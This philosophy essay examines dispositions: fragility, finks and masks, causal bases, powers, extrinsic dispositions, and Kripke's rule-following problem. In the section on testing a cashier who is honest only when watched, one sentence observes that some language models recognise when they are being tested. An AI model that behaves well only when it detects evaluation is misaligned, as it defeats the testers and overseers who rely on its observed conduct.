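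A *mimic* produces the manifestation without the disposition. Lewis's example, which he credits roughly to Daniel Nolan, is a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. Whenever the Hater of Styrofoam hears this sound, he comes and tears the dish apart. The blow and the structure that produces the sound would together cause the dish to end up broken, so the dish seems to meet Lewis's condition for being disposed to break when struck, but few people would call it fragile.

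Lewis replies that both cases show only that we must be careful about which stimulus and manifestation a word involves. A poison is something disposed to kill whoever swallows it *without an antidote*. Fragile things are disposed to break through a certain direct and standard process, which does not include an angry man breaking them by hand. Other words have no such restriction. We call HIV a lethal virus even though it mostly kills indirectly, by weakening the body's defences against other infections.

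The reply about masks threatens Lewis's own argument against the simple analysis. If he says that the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without packing, he can deny that it is disposed to break when struck. But an exact duplicate sitting unpacked on a shelf surely is disposed to break when struck. Lewis would then have to say that the two duplicates are disposed differently, which contradicts the premise he used in the case of the sorcerer's glass.

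Choi argued in 2006 that this kind of reply also rescues the simple analysis. If we can build the absence of antidotes into the stimulus, we can also build in the absence of finks. Being fragile then means that an object would break, in the standard way, if struck with no finks or masks present. The live wire would conduct if touched with no breaker attached, and the dead wire would not conduct if touched with no machine to switch it on. No intrinsic property B appears in the definition, so Choi concludes that Lewis had no good reason to introduce one.

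Lars Gundersen defended the simple analysis in a different way in 2002. He held that "if something struck it, it would break" requires only that striking and breaking go together in standard conditions, or in conditions close enough to the actual ones, not in every possible circumstance. On his view, an unusual device or a boron rod therefore doesn't refute the conditional.

The paper *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* objects that both defences risk circularity. Choi needs a list of everything that counts as a fink, mask or mimic for fragility, and it is hard to see what they have in common except that they interfere with fragility. The definition then comes close to saying that a fragile thing is one that would break unless something stopped it from behaving like a fragile thing. Gundersen does not say which conditions are standard, and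 anyone who tries to say may face the same problem.

The objection is a good one, but it also applies to Lewis, who needs to know what counts as an antidote and as the standard process of breaking. His analysis has an advantage only with finks, which it handles without a list.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a proposal that avoids such lists. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman (2008) suggest that a thing is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the detailed situations in which it is struck. The packed glass counts as fragile because it is unpacked in most of these situations. The proposal also explains how one glass can be more fragile than another, and it fits traits well, because an honest person may lie on a bad day. However, there are infinitely many possible situations, and nobody has a clear way to say what proportion of them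 a given set makes up.

The finks, masks and mimics therefore refute Ryle's simple analysis, but they do not show that a disposition needs an intrinsic basis. To reach that conclusion, Lewis needs his premise about duplicates or a separate argument that dispositions always have bases.

### The argument that every disposition has a causal basis

Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982), in *Three theses about dispositions*, offer such an argument. They imagine a fragile object that receives a knock in a deterministic world, one in which earlier conditions and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later. With its unstated last step filled in, the argument runs as follows:

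1. Determinism is true.
2. So when someone knocks the object, the conditions at that moment determine either that it breaks or that it does not break.
3. If they determine that it does not break, the object is not fragile.
4. So if the object is fragile, the conditions include something causally sufficient for the breaking.
5. The knock is not sufficient by itself, since the same knock would leave a block of steel whole. The rest of what is sufficient includes some property of the object, and that property is the causal basis of its fragility.

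Step 3 depends on the simple conditional analysis, and the packed glass is a counterexample to it. When someone knocks on the box, the glass will not break under those conditions, but it is still fragile. Lewis thinks the flaw is not serious, because when a glass does break after a blow, the breaking needs a cause, so we would still have to posit bases in most cases. This is reasonable, though "in most cases" is weaker than the claim that *every* disposition has a basis.

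The argument's reliance on determinism is a more serious limitation. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, nothing determines when a particular radium atom will decay, so step 2 fails for its disposition to decay. Prior and colleagues extend their thesis to dispositions of this kind, but they cannot use determinism to support the extension, because determinism fails in these cases. We would need another reason to think that the atom's chance of decaying comes from something distinct from its tendency to decay. And if determinism is something for physicists to discover, an argument from it cannot show that having a basis is part of what "fragile" means.

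Even in a deterministic world, the argument establishes less than Lewis's analysis requires. The sufficient condition might include things outside the object, such as the absence of packing. It might also include the fragility itself, in which case the disposition would be its own basis. Prior and colleagues therefore need a separate argument that dispositions are distinct from their bases. Those who believe in bare dispositions can accept everything before that argument.

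### How a disposition is related to its basis

Armstrong thought that a disposition is identical to its basis. We define elasticity as the property that makes things spring back after stretching or bending. Scientists find that in a rubber band the long polymer chains do this. He argued that the rubber band's elasticity is therefore the property of having those chains, much as water is H₂O. This view makes it easy to see how dispositions can be causes. If fragility is a certain structure, and that structure helps to cause the breaking, then fragility helps to cause it too.

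The difficulty for this *type-identity* theory is *multiple realisation*. Things with different structures can share a disposition, as the rubber band and the steel spring do. If elasticity is the property of having polymer chains, and also the property of having an atomic lattice like the spring's, then those two structural properties are the same property, which is false. *The Identity Theory*, a paper on this dispute, gives matches as another example. Safety matches are flammable because they contain potassium chlorate, whereas in other matches the cause is typically phosphorus sesquisulfide.

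An identity theorist can reply, as the American philosopher John Heil does, that "elastic" is an imprecise word for a range of similar properties. The elasticity of rubber is then one property and the elasticity of steel another. This avoids the contradiction, but it gives up the natural thought that rubber bands and steel springs share the property of being elastic.

Stephen Mumford prefers a *token-identity* theory, which identifies particular instances of a disposition with particular instances of its basis, rather than identifying kinds. A particular band's elasticity is its having polymer chains, and a particular spring's elasticity is its having an atomic lattice. This doesn't imply that polymer chains are atomic lattices. Armstrong conceded that the type-identity theory of the mind might have to give way to something similar.

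However, *The Identity Theory* argues that multiple realisation can occur within a single object. For example, a vial might contain two chemicals, each enough to kill on its own. The vial's poisonousness cannot be identical both with its containing one chemical and with its containing the other, since these are different states of the vial.

Identifying the poisonousness with the vial's containing both chemicals does not help either. Suppose Jones is immune to one of them and drinks from the vial. The other chemical alone kills him, so the presence of both did not cause his death. In another example, from J. L. Mackie, a piece of cloth may absorb water both into its fibres and into the spaces between them.

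Mumford could answer that the vial has two deadly dispositions, one for each chemical. But anyone who divides dispositions this way could also have divided elasticity into the elasticity of rubber and the elasticity of steel, and would not have needed to move from types to tokens. The argument is convincing against anyone who adopts token identity only to escape multiple realisation, but, as the paper acknowledges, it does not refute those who hold the view for other reasons.

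Prior and her co-authors take a disposition to be a *second-order* property, the property of having some other property that plays a certain causal role. For something to be elastic is for it to have some property that makes it spring back. Rubber and steel both have such a property, so they are elastic in the same sense. The vial is poisonous because it contains something that would kill whoever drank it, and a second such chemical poses no problem. McKitrick points out that wine glasses and eggshells are both fragile despite their very different structures, as we would expect on this view.

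Of the three accounts, the second-order view copes best with multiple realisation. What it makes harder to understand is how fragility could cause anything.

### Whether a second-order disposition causes anything

When a fragile glass breaks, the blow and the structure of the glass are together enough to cause the breaking, which leaves no causal role for any other property of the glass. On the second-order view, fragility is a property distinct from the structure, so Prior and colleagues argue that it causes nothing. Philosophers call this an *exclusion argument* because the structure, as the causal basis of the disposition, excludes the disposition as a cause.

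Prior and colleagues accept this conclusion, but it is awkward, particularly for traits. It would mean that a woman's honesty never causes her to hand anything back, and that some state of her brain does so instead.

Lewis leans towards the second-order view but does not think that dispositions are powerless. In *Finkish Dispositions* he suggests that a single event joins with the blow to break the glass. This event is the glass's having a certain structure and also, perhaps in another sense, its having the second-order property of fragility, so the two do not compete as causes. Lewis calls this suggestion complicated and contentious. His analysis does not depend on it, because the analysis leaves open whether fragility is the structure or the property of having some such structure.

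McKitrick instead rejects the assumption that a complete explanation rules out any other. In an example from Stephen Yablo, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck, but its being red also mattered. Its being red explains the pecking better, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle. Similarly, a glass that broke would still have broken if its structure had been different but equally weak, so its fragility seems relevant to the breaking.

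The comparison is imperfect because we define "fragile" in terms of breaking but do not define "red" as whatever makes pigeons peck. Saying "it broke because it was fragile" is therefore still somewhat like saying that opium causes sleep because it has a dormitive virtue. This gives us reason to think the explanation tells us little, but not that it is false.

### What behaviour can show about an unknown basis

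On Lewis's analysis, a fragile glass has some intrinsic property that would combine with a blow to break it, but the analysis doesn't specify which. Behaviour can therefore justify calling the glass fragile even if we don't know its structure. Lewis can also agree that the colleague with the unusual brain scan was honest all along, since the scan only shows which intrinsic property is the basis of her honesty.

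But the behaviour has to be evidence of something in the thing itself, and repeating a test may not provide such evidence. Someone who touched Martin's dead wire a hundred times would get a current every time and wrongly conclude that the wire had been live all along. He would do better to disconnect the machine and touch the wire again. Similarly, he could find out about the styrofoam dish by striking it where the Hater of Styrofoam cannot hear. The camera over the till works like a mimic, because it makes a dishonest cashier behave honestly, and a manager could learn a good deal about the cashier by switching it off.

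If a thing or person behaves the same way in many different surroundings, the most likely explanation is usually that the cause lies in that thing or person. A tester can gather this causal-role evidence without examining internal makeup.

Changing the surroundings does not always reveal a disposition or its basis. No blow will ever reveal the fragility of the sorcerer's glass, so an observer has to rely on its likeness to other glasses and needs some reason to think they are alike inside. The corruptible official keeps the same temperament in every setting, and he may refuse hypothetical bribes however often he is interviewed. Lewis also describes a glass that would lose one basis for fragility when struck and immediately gain another. It would break, and the tester would be right that it had been fragile, but anyone who examined the pieces would be wrong about what had made it fragile before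 the blow.

Lewis's requirement also means that a discovery about the basis could show that a thing lacks a disposition even if all its behaviour suggests otherwise. Physicists regard negative charge as an intrinsic property of electrons. Lewis imagines them discovering that it depends on the state of a surrounding aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought filled space. He accepts that electrons would then turn out not to be disposed to repel one another, because he thinks this is needed to get the right answer about Willie. A follower of Ryle would still say that electrons are disposed to repel one another, because they would move apart exactly as before.

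## The view that some dispositions lack an intrinsic ground

An annealed pane breaks easily because of how its atoms are arranged and bonded, and the bonds depend on the negative charge of electrons. Calling an electron negatively charged means, among other things, that it is disposed to repel other electrons. Physicists don't know what in the electron makes it do this, and many philosophers think nothing in the electron does. If these philosophers are right, Armstrong was wrong to look for a categorical property behind every disposition.

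Other philosophers reject a different part of the view that Armstrong and Lewis shared. A key may lose its power to open a door when somebody changes the lock, even though the key has not changed. This suggests that some dispositions depend on things outside their bearers. One can accept either objection without the other. An electron's charge may have no further ground and still belong to the electron whatever its surroundings, and the key has notches that help explain why it used to open the door.

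### Dispositional essentialism

Lewis and Armstrong hold that charge is a categorical property, which the laws of nature link to attraction and repulsion. On their view, the laws could have been different, so the same property could have gone with quite different behaviour. Philosophers call the inner nature that would stay the same under different laws a *quiddity*, and the view that properties have quiddities *quidditism*. Robert Black, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, remarks that on Lewis's view a fundamental property has almost nothing to it besides being that property and not another.

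*Dispositional essentialism* is the view that at least some properties consist in what they dispose their bearers to do. Suppose someone describes a world in which mass and charge have exchanged roles, so that charge makes things hard to accelerate and mass makes them attract or repel as charges do here. Everything in that world looks and behaves exactly as it does in ours. Lewis has to count it as a different possibility. A dispositional essentialist about mass and charge says that whatever plays the part of charge *is* charge, so the person has only described our own world with the names swapped. On this view Coulomb's law, which gives the force between two charges, holds in every possible world that contains charge, whereas on Lewis's view charge could have obeyed some other law.

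George Molnar, Stephen Mumford and Alexander Bird all defend versions of dispositional essentialism, but they disagree about how far it extends. Molnar, like Ellis and Lierse, exempts properties of space and time, such as location. Mumford argues that if powers already determine what things do, laws of nature are unnecessary, but Bird rejects that conclusion. Bird also limits the view to fundamental properties. Kimpton-Nye (2025), in *Algorithmic AI Consciousness*, describes Bird's example of aromatic compounds such as benzene. Bird argues that a compound is aromatic because of the structure of its bonds and electrons rather than anything it would do. So he can agree with Armstrong that a pane is fragile because of its structure, and disagree only about the properties of the pane's smallest constituents.

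Some go further and treat even shape as a disposition. D. H. Mellor argued in 1974 that if something is triangular, then anyone who counted its corners correctly would reach three, so "triangular" implies a conditional just as "fragile" does. Choi replies with the example of a triangle that would turn itself into a rectangle as soon as anybody began to count. It is triangular now, but the count would come to four. Choi can still hold that "fragile" implies a conditional, because he denies that a glass that would toughen itself when struck is fragile. Lewis thinks such a glass is fragile, so he cannot distinguish fragility from triangularity in this way.

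### The argument from physics

Why believe that charge has no further ground? The most common argument starts from what physicists have found out about the smallest particles:

1. The fundamental properties of electrons and quarks, such as charge and spin, are dispositions.
2. Electrons and quarks have no parts.
3. So the arrangement or properties of their parts cannot be the causal basis of these dispositions.
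4. So these dispositions are bare.

There is good evidence for step 2. In the late 1960s physicists at Stanford fired electrons at protons and found that some bounced off at wide angles, as if they had hit something small and hard inside, which turned out to be quarks. Experimenters have since tested electrons in collisions at much higher energies and found no sign of smaller parts, down to about a thousandth of the width of a proton. They may yet find some, but the same question would then arise about those parts.

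If the argument worked, it would prove more than dispositional essentialists need. Armstrong held that bare dispositions are impossible, so one merely possible case would refute him, but this argument would show that bare dispositions are actually common.

Neil Williams objects to the last step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepts that electrons have no parts but denies that this leaves their dispositions without a ground. The electron as a whole might have a categorical property on which its charge depends, just as a perfectly uniform ball would be round even if it had no parts. He adds that physicists describe particles only by their dispositions because all they can do is "poke and prod at them with bombardments" and watch what happens. Such experiments would reveal a categorical property only through its effects.

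Williams is right that the conclusion does not follow, but the physics removes the usual reason for expecting a ground. Engineers believe in the compressed surface of toughened glass because they can measure it with a polariscope as well as by breaking panes. There would be no comparable evidence for the categorical property behind charge. Dispositional essentialists therefore object, as Kimpton-Nye reports, that it would have no causal role and nobody could ever know about it. Williams thinks there are good metaphysical reasons to believe in it anyway, so the dispute returns to arguments like Armstrong's about truthmakers.

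### Whether a bare disposition makes sense

Michael Smith and Daniel Stoljar argued in 1998 that bare dispositions have an unacceptable consequence. An electron that never comes near another would still repel one if they met. On the standard account of such conditionals, which Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed, this is true because a possible world in which the two meet and repel each other is more like ours than any in which they meet and don't. If charge had a categorical ground, the first world could be more like ours because the electron has the same ground there and the same laws apply. If charge is bare, the first world seems to be more like ours without resembling it in any particular respect.

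McKitrick replies that the two worlds are alike in that the electron in each is disposed to repel other electrons. Smith and Stoljar might object that this likeness is too relational to count, since it concerns what happens in other possible worlds. But two people can be alike in living within a mile of Boston, or in being shorter than a third person, and she sees no reason why worlds cannot be alike in a similar way.

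This reply would be circular if McKitrick were trying to explain dispositions by the likeness of possible worlds, but somebody who believes in bare dispositions doesn't need to do that. She can take the disposition as basic and use it to explain why the conditional is true. In doing so, she gives up the hope of reducing every claim about what *would* happen to claims about what does happen. McKitrick, following Stalnaker, points out that this reduction needs a stock of purely categorical facts to start from, and that physicists' descriptions of the basic constituents of matter are full of causes and dispositions. McKitrick concludes that nobody has shown bare dispositions to be impossible, which does not establish that charge is one.

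### The regress of pure powers

Even if a single bare disposition is possible, it may be impossible for *every* property to be a power. Armstrong complained that things in such a world would be "always re-packing their bags" and never travel anywhere, because when one power manifested itself, something would only gain or lose other powers.

If all properties are powers, a difficulty remains even if one replies that gaining a power is a real change. A wire changes when it becomes live, but the burn and jerk of the arm it causes in someone who touches it would also consist only in the gain and loss of powers. Molnar's version avoids the difficulty because it does not treat location as a power. Two electrons that repel each other end up further apart, which on his view is more than a gain or loss of powers.

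E. J. Lowe raised a related problem about identity. If a power is simply the power to produce a certain manifestation, then which power it is depends on what that manifestation is. If the manifestation is another power, the same applies to that one. The result is either an infinite regress or a circle, and it seems that nothing determines which power any of them is.

Bird answered this in "The Regress of Pure Powers?" (2007) with an idea from graph theory, the mathematics of points and the lines that connect them. Each power is represented by a point, with an arrow to the power that is its manifestation. (Stimuli also need arrows, omitted here for simplicity.) If A leads to B, B leads to C, and C leads to A, rotating the labels leaves the pattern unchanged, so the pattern does not determine which power is which. If C leads back to B instead, A is the only power that nothing leads to, B is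 the only one that two powers lead to, and C is the remaining one. The pattern of arrows then fixes the identity of each point, although the points have no nature of their own.

So Lowe's circle need not be vicious, but the real pattern of powers has to be asymmetric in the right way. If Coulomb's law were the only law, the pattern would be symmetric, because one could swap positive and negative charge throughout and every particle would attract and repel just as before. Bird can point out that other laws break the symmetry. The weak nuclear force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity, acts differently on particles and their oppositely charged antiparticles. But it would be odd if positive and negative charge were distinct properties only because of radioactive decay.

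David Yates proposes a different way to stop the regress. He keeps all *fundamental* properties as powers but allows larger things to have categorical properties. A sphere is a surface whose points are all the same distance from a centre, a definition that doesn't mention anything a sphere would do. An object may fit this definition because of the arrangement of particles whose only properties are powers. Its shape would then depend on the powers, but the shape could also help to settle which powers they are, since some powers manifest as changes of shape or position. Yates accepts that the dependence goes both ways, though many philosophers think that if one thing depends on another for what it is, the other cannot also depend on it.

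Kimpton-Nye applies this proposal to the question of whether AI systems could be conscious. An algorithm is a set of rules that settle which output would follow from which input, so he grants that a system built on algorithms may consist entirely of dispositions. But many philosophers think of pain as a categorical property, defined by how it feels, that explains why people in pain pull their hands away. A system made only of dispositions would then seem unable to have pain. Kimpton-Nye replies that if powers can give rise to categorical properties such as being spherical, an algorithmic system might give rise to categorical experiences, which would help to fix the identity of its dispositions and so explain them. He concludes that nothing rules out conscious AI in principle, and suggests looking for evidence in what the systems do, as researchers do with octopuses. He does not claim to have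 shown that any system is conscious. The comparison with spheres is limited, because we can see how an arrangement of particles could satisfy the definition of a sphere, but nobody has a definition of pain that we could check an arrangement against. It is also unclear why his opponents should accept that an AI system has only dispositions, since the computer that runs the algorithm has a shape and a structure, just as a brain does.

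### Properties that are both qualities and powers

C. B. Martin and John Heil hold that every property is both a categorical property and a power, a position known as the *powerful qualities* view. A ball's roundness, for example, is a quality we can describe in purely geometrical terms, and it also disposes the ball to roll down a slope and to leave a hollow in wet sand. On Martin's view, the quality and the powers are a single property that we can think of in two ways.

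The view has some appeal, because it is hard to imagine something keeping its round shape under the same laws and losing all disposition to roll, and equally hard to think of roundness as nothing more than a disposition. But it is difficult to explain how one thing can be both a quality and a power. A quality is supposed to be complete in itself, while a power is directed at something that may never happen, and calling them identical doesn't explain how they could be.

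Charge is also a much less favourable example than roundness. We know which quality roundness is because we can define it, but nobody can say which quality charge is. The view therefore seems to leave us with a hidden nature much like Lewis's quiddities, except that this one could not have been paired with different behaviour.

On the powerful qualities view, every disposition has a categorical side. Since this quality is the disposition itself, it is not a further property that underlies and explains the disposition, so the view does not seem to satisfy Armstrong's demand. For example, it tells us that an electron's charge makes it repel other electrons and that charge is also a quality, but it gives no further explanation of the repulsion.

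### Ramseyan humility

Lewis accepted that fundamental properties have hidden natures and argued in "Ramseyan Humility" (2009) that we can never find out what they are. His argument uses a technique devised by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Lewis begins by supposing that science has been a complete success.

1. Suppose we have a true and complete theory, T, of the fundamental properties. It contains names for them, such as "charge" and "spin", together with older vocabulary in which we can describe everything we observe.
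2. Replace each of these names with a variable, and say only that there are *some* properties that are related to one another and to our observations as T describes. In symbols, T(charge, spin, …) becomes

> ∃x₁ ∃x₂ … T(x₁, x₂, …)

3. This new sentence, the *Ramsey sentence* of T, implies exactly the same things about what we observe as T does. No observation could therefore support T without supporting the Ramsey sentence equally well.
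4. The Ramsey sentence tells us that something plays the role of charge and something plays the role of spin. It does not tell us what.
5. If quidditism is true, other properties could have played these roles. Two of the actual properties might have exchanged places, or a property that exists nowhere in our world might have taken the place of one that does.
6. We would then have made all the same observations. So our observations cannot tell us which properties actually play the roles.

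The argument depends mostly on step 5, which Molnar, Mumford and Bird reject for powers like charge. If charge just is whatever makes things attract and repel as Coulomb's law describes, then no other property could have played that role, and someone who knows the role knows the property.

Lewis was not troubled by his conclusion, because he thought nobody had promised him that he could know everything. But it is a serious problem for anyone who thinks we must know a disposition's categorical ground before we may attribute the disposition. If Lewis is right, nobody can know the categorical ground of an electron's charge, so under this requirement physicists would have no right to say that electrons repel each other. An engineer could not call a pane fragile either. She may know how its atoms are arranged, but that arrangement makes the pane fragile only because of the bonds between the atoms,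 and the bonds depend on charge.

Someone who thinks we must know a disposition's ground might say that knowing how a thing's parts are arranged is enough. That is reasonable, but it replaces the demand to know the whole ground with a demand to know some of the structure, and an electron may have no structure. Physicists know that electrons repel each other, so being justified in ascribing a disposition cannot always require knowing its categorical ground. Lewis never required this knowledge either, since his analysis does not specify which intrinsic property is the basis.

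Bird turns this kind of ignorance into an objection to quidditism. As Kimpton-Nye explains it, if different properties can play the same role, then two of them might play the role of charge in our world, with some electrons having one and some the other. No experiment could rule this out. But "charge" is supposed to mean *the* property that plays the role, so if there were two, the word would not refer to anything. A quidditist therefore cannot know that "charge" refers to a property. Lewis could reply that the word would then refer ambiguously to both, as "jade" turned out to refer to two minerals, and that most of what physicists say about charge would still be true. But he would have to accept that there might be two fundamental properties where no possible experiment could detect more than one, and many people will take that as a reason to reject quidditism.

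Jonathan Schaffer's "Quiddistic Knowledge" (2005) makes a different objection, which does not depend on rejecting quidditism. A brain in a vat could have the same experiences as a person with hands, but few philosophers conclude that nobody knows he has hands. If we can know things without ruling out every possibility that would look the same, perhaps we can know that charge plays the charge role even though something else might have done so. This seems right, but "charge" is just our name for whatever plays that role, so it takes little to know that charge plays it. Lewis could accept that we know this and still deny that we know what charge is like in itself.

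### The key and the changed lock

An electron's charge at least seems to belong to the electron, but a key's power to open a particular door depends partly on the lock. The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker described a key that could open his front door until somebody fitted a different kind of lock. The key had not changed, but it could no longer open the door. If the power to open his door is a disposition, then exact duplicates under the same laws can differ in their dispositions, which Lewis denied.

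McKitrick gives several more examples. A town without defences is vulnerable, but it stops being vulnerable when somebody builds a fortress around it, even if nothing in the town has changed. An object can stop being visible when somebody puts it in a box. An object's weight, an example she takes from Stephen Yablo, depends on where the object is. A suitcase that shows 30 kilograms on a bathroom scale on Earth would show about 5 on the Moon.

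To show that these are dispositions, she applies the tests that philosophers apply to fragility, and vulnerability meets all of them. It has a typical manifestation, harm, and typical circumstances in which the harm occurs, such as an attack. It is usually true of a vulnerable thing that it would suffer harm if attacked, and vulnerability can be described as the disposition to suffer harm if attacked.

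She also sets aside cases that only look extrinsic. Anything can be described by reference to something else. If roundness were Jennifer's favourite property, we could describe it by mentioning her, but a ball would still be round if she left the room. Similarly, an old house may be fragile for a house but much stronger than a wine glass. We use the comparison with other houses to specify a degree of fragility, and the house may have that degree of fragility whatever surrounds it. The town is different because the fortress removes the vulnerability itself, not just a description of it.

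Shoemaker did not accept that the key had lost a genuine property. A defender of intrinsic dispositions can say that the key's real disposition is to open locks of a certain type. The key had this disposition before the locksmith came and still has it, as one could show by trying it on another door with the old type of lock. Molnar thought "disposed to open Shoemaker's front door" was only a roundabout way of referring to this general disposition.

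The key surely does have the general disposition, but it is harder to believe that people mean only this when they say that a key opens the front door. If they did, it would still be true to say that the key opens the front door after the lock is replaced, because the key still opens locks of the old type. Yet someone who comes home to find that his key no longer works has learned of a change. So it seems better to say that the key has two dispositions, one of which it can lose without any change in the key itself.

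People use the word "visible" in two senses and switch between them easily. In the first, which is extrinsic, a coin in a safe is not visible, because nobody can see it there. In the second, which probably isn't extrinsic, the coin is visible and a virus is not, because people could see the coin if somebody took it out.

Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, rejects McKitrick's examples and her definition, partly because an object can have a disposition even in a world that contains nothing else. This may undermine the example of the key, since it is odd to say that a key could open Shoemaker's door in a world without doors. But it does not undermine the example of vulnerability, because a town alone in the universe would have no defences around it and so could well be vulnerable. Vulnerability is extrinsic because something outside the town could take it away.

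Physics may supply a better example than any of these. In the standard theory of particles, electrons have mass because they interact with the Higgs field, which fills all of space. In the first instant after the Big Bang, the field had a different value and electrons had no mass, although the laws were the same. William Bauer argued in 2011 that the ground of a particle's mass is therefore partly outside the particle. This is close to the case Lewis imagined, in which an electron's charge depends on an aether. A defender of intrinsic dispositions can extend Molnar's point about the key and say that the electron always had a disposition to acquire mass in the right kind of field. But then mass itself is not an intrinsic property, though most people would have given it as a clear example of one.

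An extrinsic disposition can have an intrinsic ground. Contessa (2010), in *Do Extrinsic Dispositions Need Extrinsic Causal Bases?*, argues that one can reject the claim that all dispositions are intrinsic and still hold that all their causal bases are. A key's power to open a door depends on the lock, but the property of the key that helps to turn the lock is the shape of its notches, which is intrinsic. The lock can be counted among the circumstances in which the key operates. Vulnerability is a less clear case, because the absence of a fortress helps to explain why attackers succeed and could count as part of either the basis or the circumstances. The same choice arises with a language model's prompt, which may count as part of the system or part of its surroundings.

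These examples do not rescue the simple conditional analysis by themselves either. Lewis's premise that duplicates are always disposed alike looks false if McKitrick is right, but for the case of the sorcerer's glass he needs only the narrower premise that duplicates are equally *fragile*. Most people would accept this about two glasses from the same production line, whether or not they think duplicate keys can differ in their dispositions.

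With people, the general disposition is often the one we care about. Suppose a man loses his wages at the local casino every Friday. Then the casino shuts down, and he starts bringing his wages home. He is no longer disposed to lose them on Fridays, and his family can rely on that as long as the casino stays shut. But if he hasn't changed in any other way, few people would say he has overcome his weakness for gambling, and his wife would have good reason to worry about a holiday in Las Vegas.

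## When different causes produce the same behaviour

The gambler's family have seen him bring his wages home every Friday since the casino closed. They could not learn from another twenty Fridays whether he has overcome his weakness, because he would bring the money home either way. They might find out by seeing whether he gambles during a weekend in Las Vegas.

A record of conduct always fits several accounts of what a person would do in other situations. Well-chosen tests can rule some of them out. People often confuse this difficulty with another, which no test of conduct can reduce. Even if we knew what a person or a machine would do in every possible situation, we might not know what inside them produced the conduct, since very different causes could lead to the same behaviour.

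### More evidence and more varied evidence

Suppose a manager is sure that a new cashier is either honest or an *image-manager*, someone who cares only about looking honest. An honest cashier tells the truth 95 per cent of the time, whether or not anyone is watching. An image-manager tells the truth 95 per cent of the time when watched and 30 per cent of the time when not. At first the manager thinks the two equally likely. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, tells her how to change the odds that he is honest:

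> new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if he is honest ÷ probability of the evidence if he is an image-manager)

When she sees him tell the truth under the camera, she multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.95, which is 1, so even twenty such acts leave the odds unchanged. If he tells the truth when he thinks nobody is watching, she multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.2. Three such acts multiply the odds by about 32, which takes even odds to a probability of about 97 per cent. One lie in that situation would divide the odds by 14.

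The twenty acts under the camera don't help to separate honesty from image-management, because both lead to the same conduct under a camera. But if the manager had also worried that the cashier might lie half the time to everybody, the same acts would have favoured honesty over that possibility by about 376,000 to one. More evidence of one kind is useful only against a rival explanation that predicts different behaviour in that kind of situation.

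The 97 per cent figure depends on several assumptions. If only one cashier in ten were honest to begin with, the same three acts would leave the manager about 78 per cent sure. She also has to know the percentages, and the acts have to be independent, so three questions about the same banknote may count for little more than one. The cashier must also believe that nobody is watching. If he suspects a hidden camera, she learns nothing from the supposedly unwatched acts. Some language models similarly recognise that they are being tested.

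The most important assumption is that no third hypothesis fits. Suppose some cashiers are as truthful as the honest ones about small change, whether or not they are watched, but less truthful about large sums. If the manager had thought all three types equally likely, three truthful acts over small change would leave her only 49 per cent sure that her cashier was honest. She could repeat the test with a large sum, but there is always another hypothesis of this sort, such as that he is honest about any sum until the shop is about to close down.

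### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke used a hypothesis of this sort to raise a deeper problem, which he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Somebody asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that if she wants to use "plus" as she always has, she should answer 5, because what she used to mean by it was *quus*:

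> x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
>
> x quus y = 5, otherwise

All her past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus.

The sceptic asks which fact about her mind or behaviour makes it true that she meant plus. He isn't asking how anyone could find out what she meant, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, he allows her a perfect memory and access to every relevant fact. She may say that she had learned a general rule for adding. But the rule consists of words or symbols too, and the sceptic can suggest that she meant something odd by those.

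An obvious answer is that she was disposed to say 125. Handfield and Bird's *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* describes two people, Don and Van, who have so far given the same answers to small sums. Don means plus and Van means quus. Asked for 68 + 57, Don would say 125 and Van would say 5, so they differ now, just as the two panes in the warehouse differ although nobody strikes them.

Kripke makes three objections to this answer. The first is that nobody is disposed to give the sum of two numbers that are too long to read in a lifetime. The sceptic can therefore redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for numbers of that size, and a person's dispositions will fit both functions.

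The second objection is that the dispositional account counts some mistakes as correct answers. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. If what he means depends only on what he is disposed to say, then he means a function for which 28 is the right answer, and he has not made a mistake. The third objection is that meaning plus determines what a person *should* say if she wants to keep to what she meant, whereas a disposition determines only what she *would* say.

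The philosopher Simon Blackburn answered the objection about large numbers by comparing people with glasses. A glass is disposed to break in infinitely many places, including Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian replied that a glass on Alpha Centauri could be the same kind of glass, whereas a woman who could add such large numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. With that brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would conclude from this that she has the potential to become world champion.

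### Whether a poor memory is a mask

Martin and Heil (1998), in *Rules and powers*, defended the dispositional answer differently. According to Handfield and Bird, they pointed out that Kripke relies on the simple conditional analysis. He assumes that if someone would answer 456 when asked for 189 + 277, she is disposed to give that answer and not the right one, 466. Finks and masks show that this does not follow. A packed glass is disposed to break even though it would not break if struck. Similarly, a woman disposed to answer 466 may answer 456 because a loud noise makes her forget to carry. The noise masks her disposition, and her answer is a mistake because it is not the one she was disposed to give.

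This works well for the noise, but Handfield and Bird object that many mistakes have causes inside the person. They compare two men who drink milk. Joon's body does not make lactase, the enzyme that breaks down the sugar in milk, so he adds some to his drink and avoids a stomach ache. He is still lactose intolerant, but the added enzyme masks it. Jim's body makes its own lactase, so we would say that he isn't lactose intolerant, not that he has an intolerance with a permanent mask inside him. If that is right, then a man whose memory will never hold a twenty-digit number does not have a masked disposition to add such numbers in his head.

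Martin and Heil could follow Lewis, who accepted that one thing can have opposite dispositions. The man would then be disposed to answer 466 because of one part of his make-up and 456 because of another. But they would still need to explain why only the disposition to answer 466 fixes what he means by "plus". Handfield and Bird call this the *privileging problem*.

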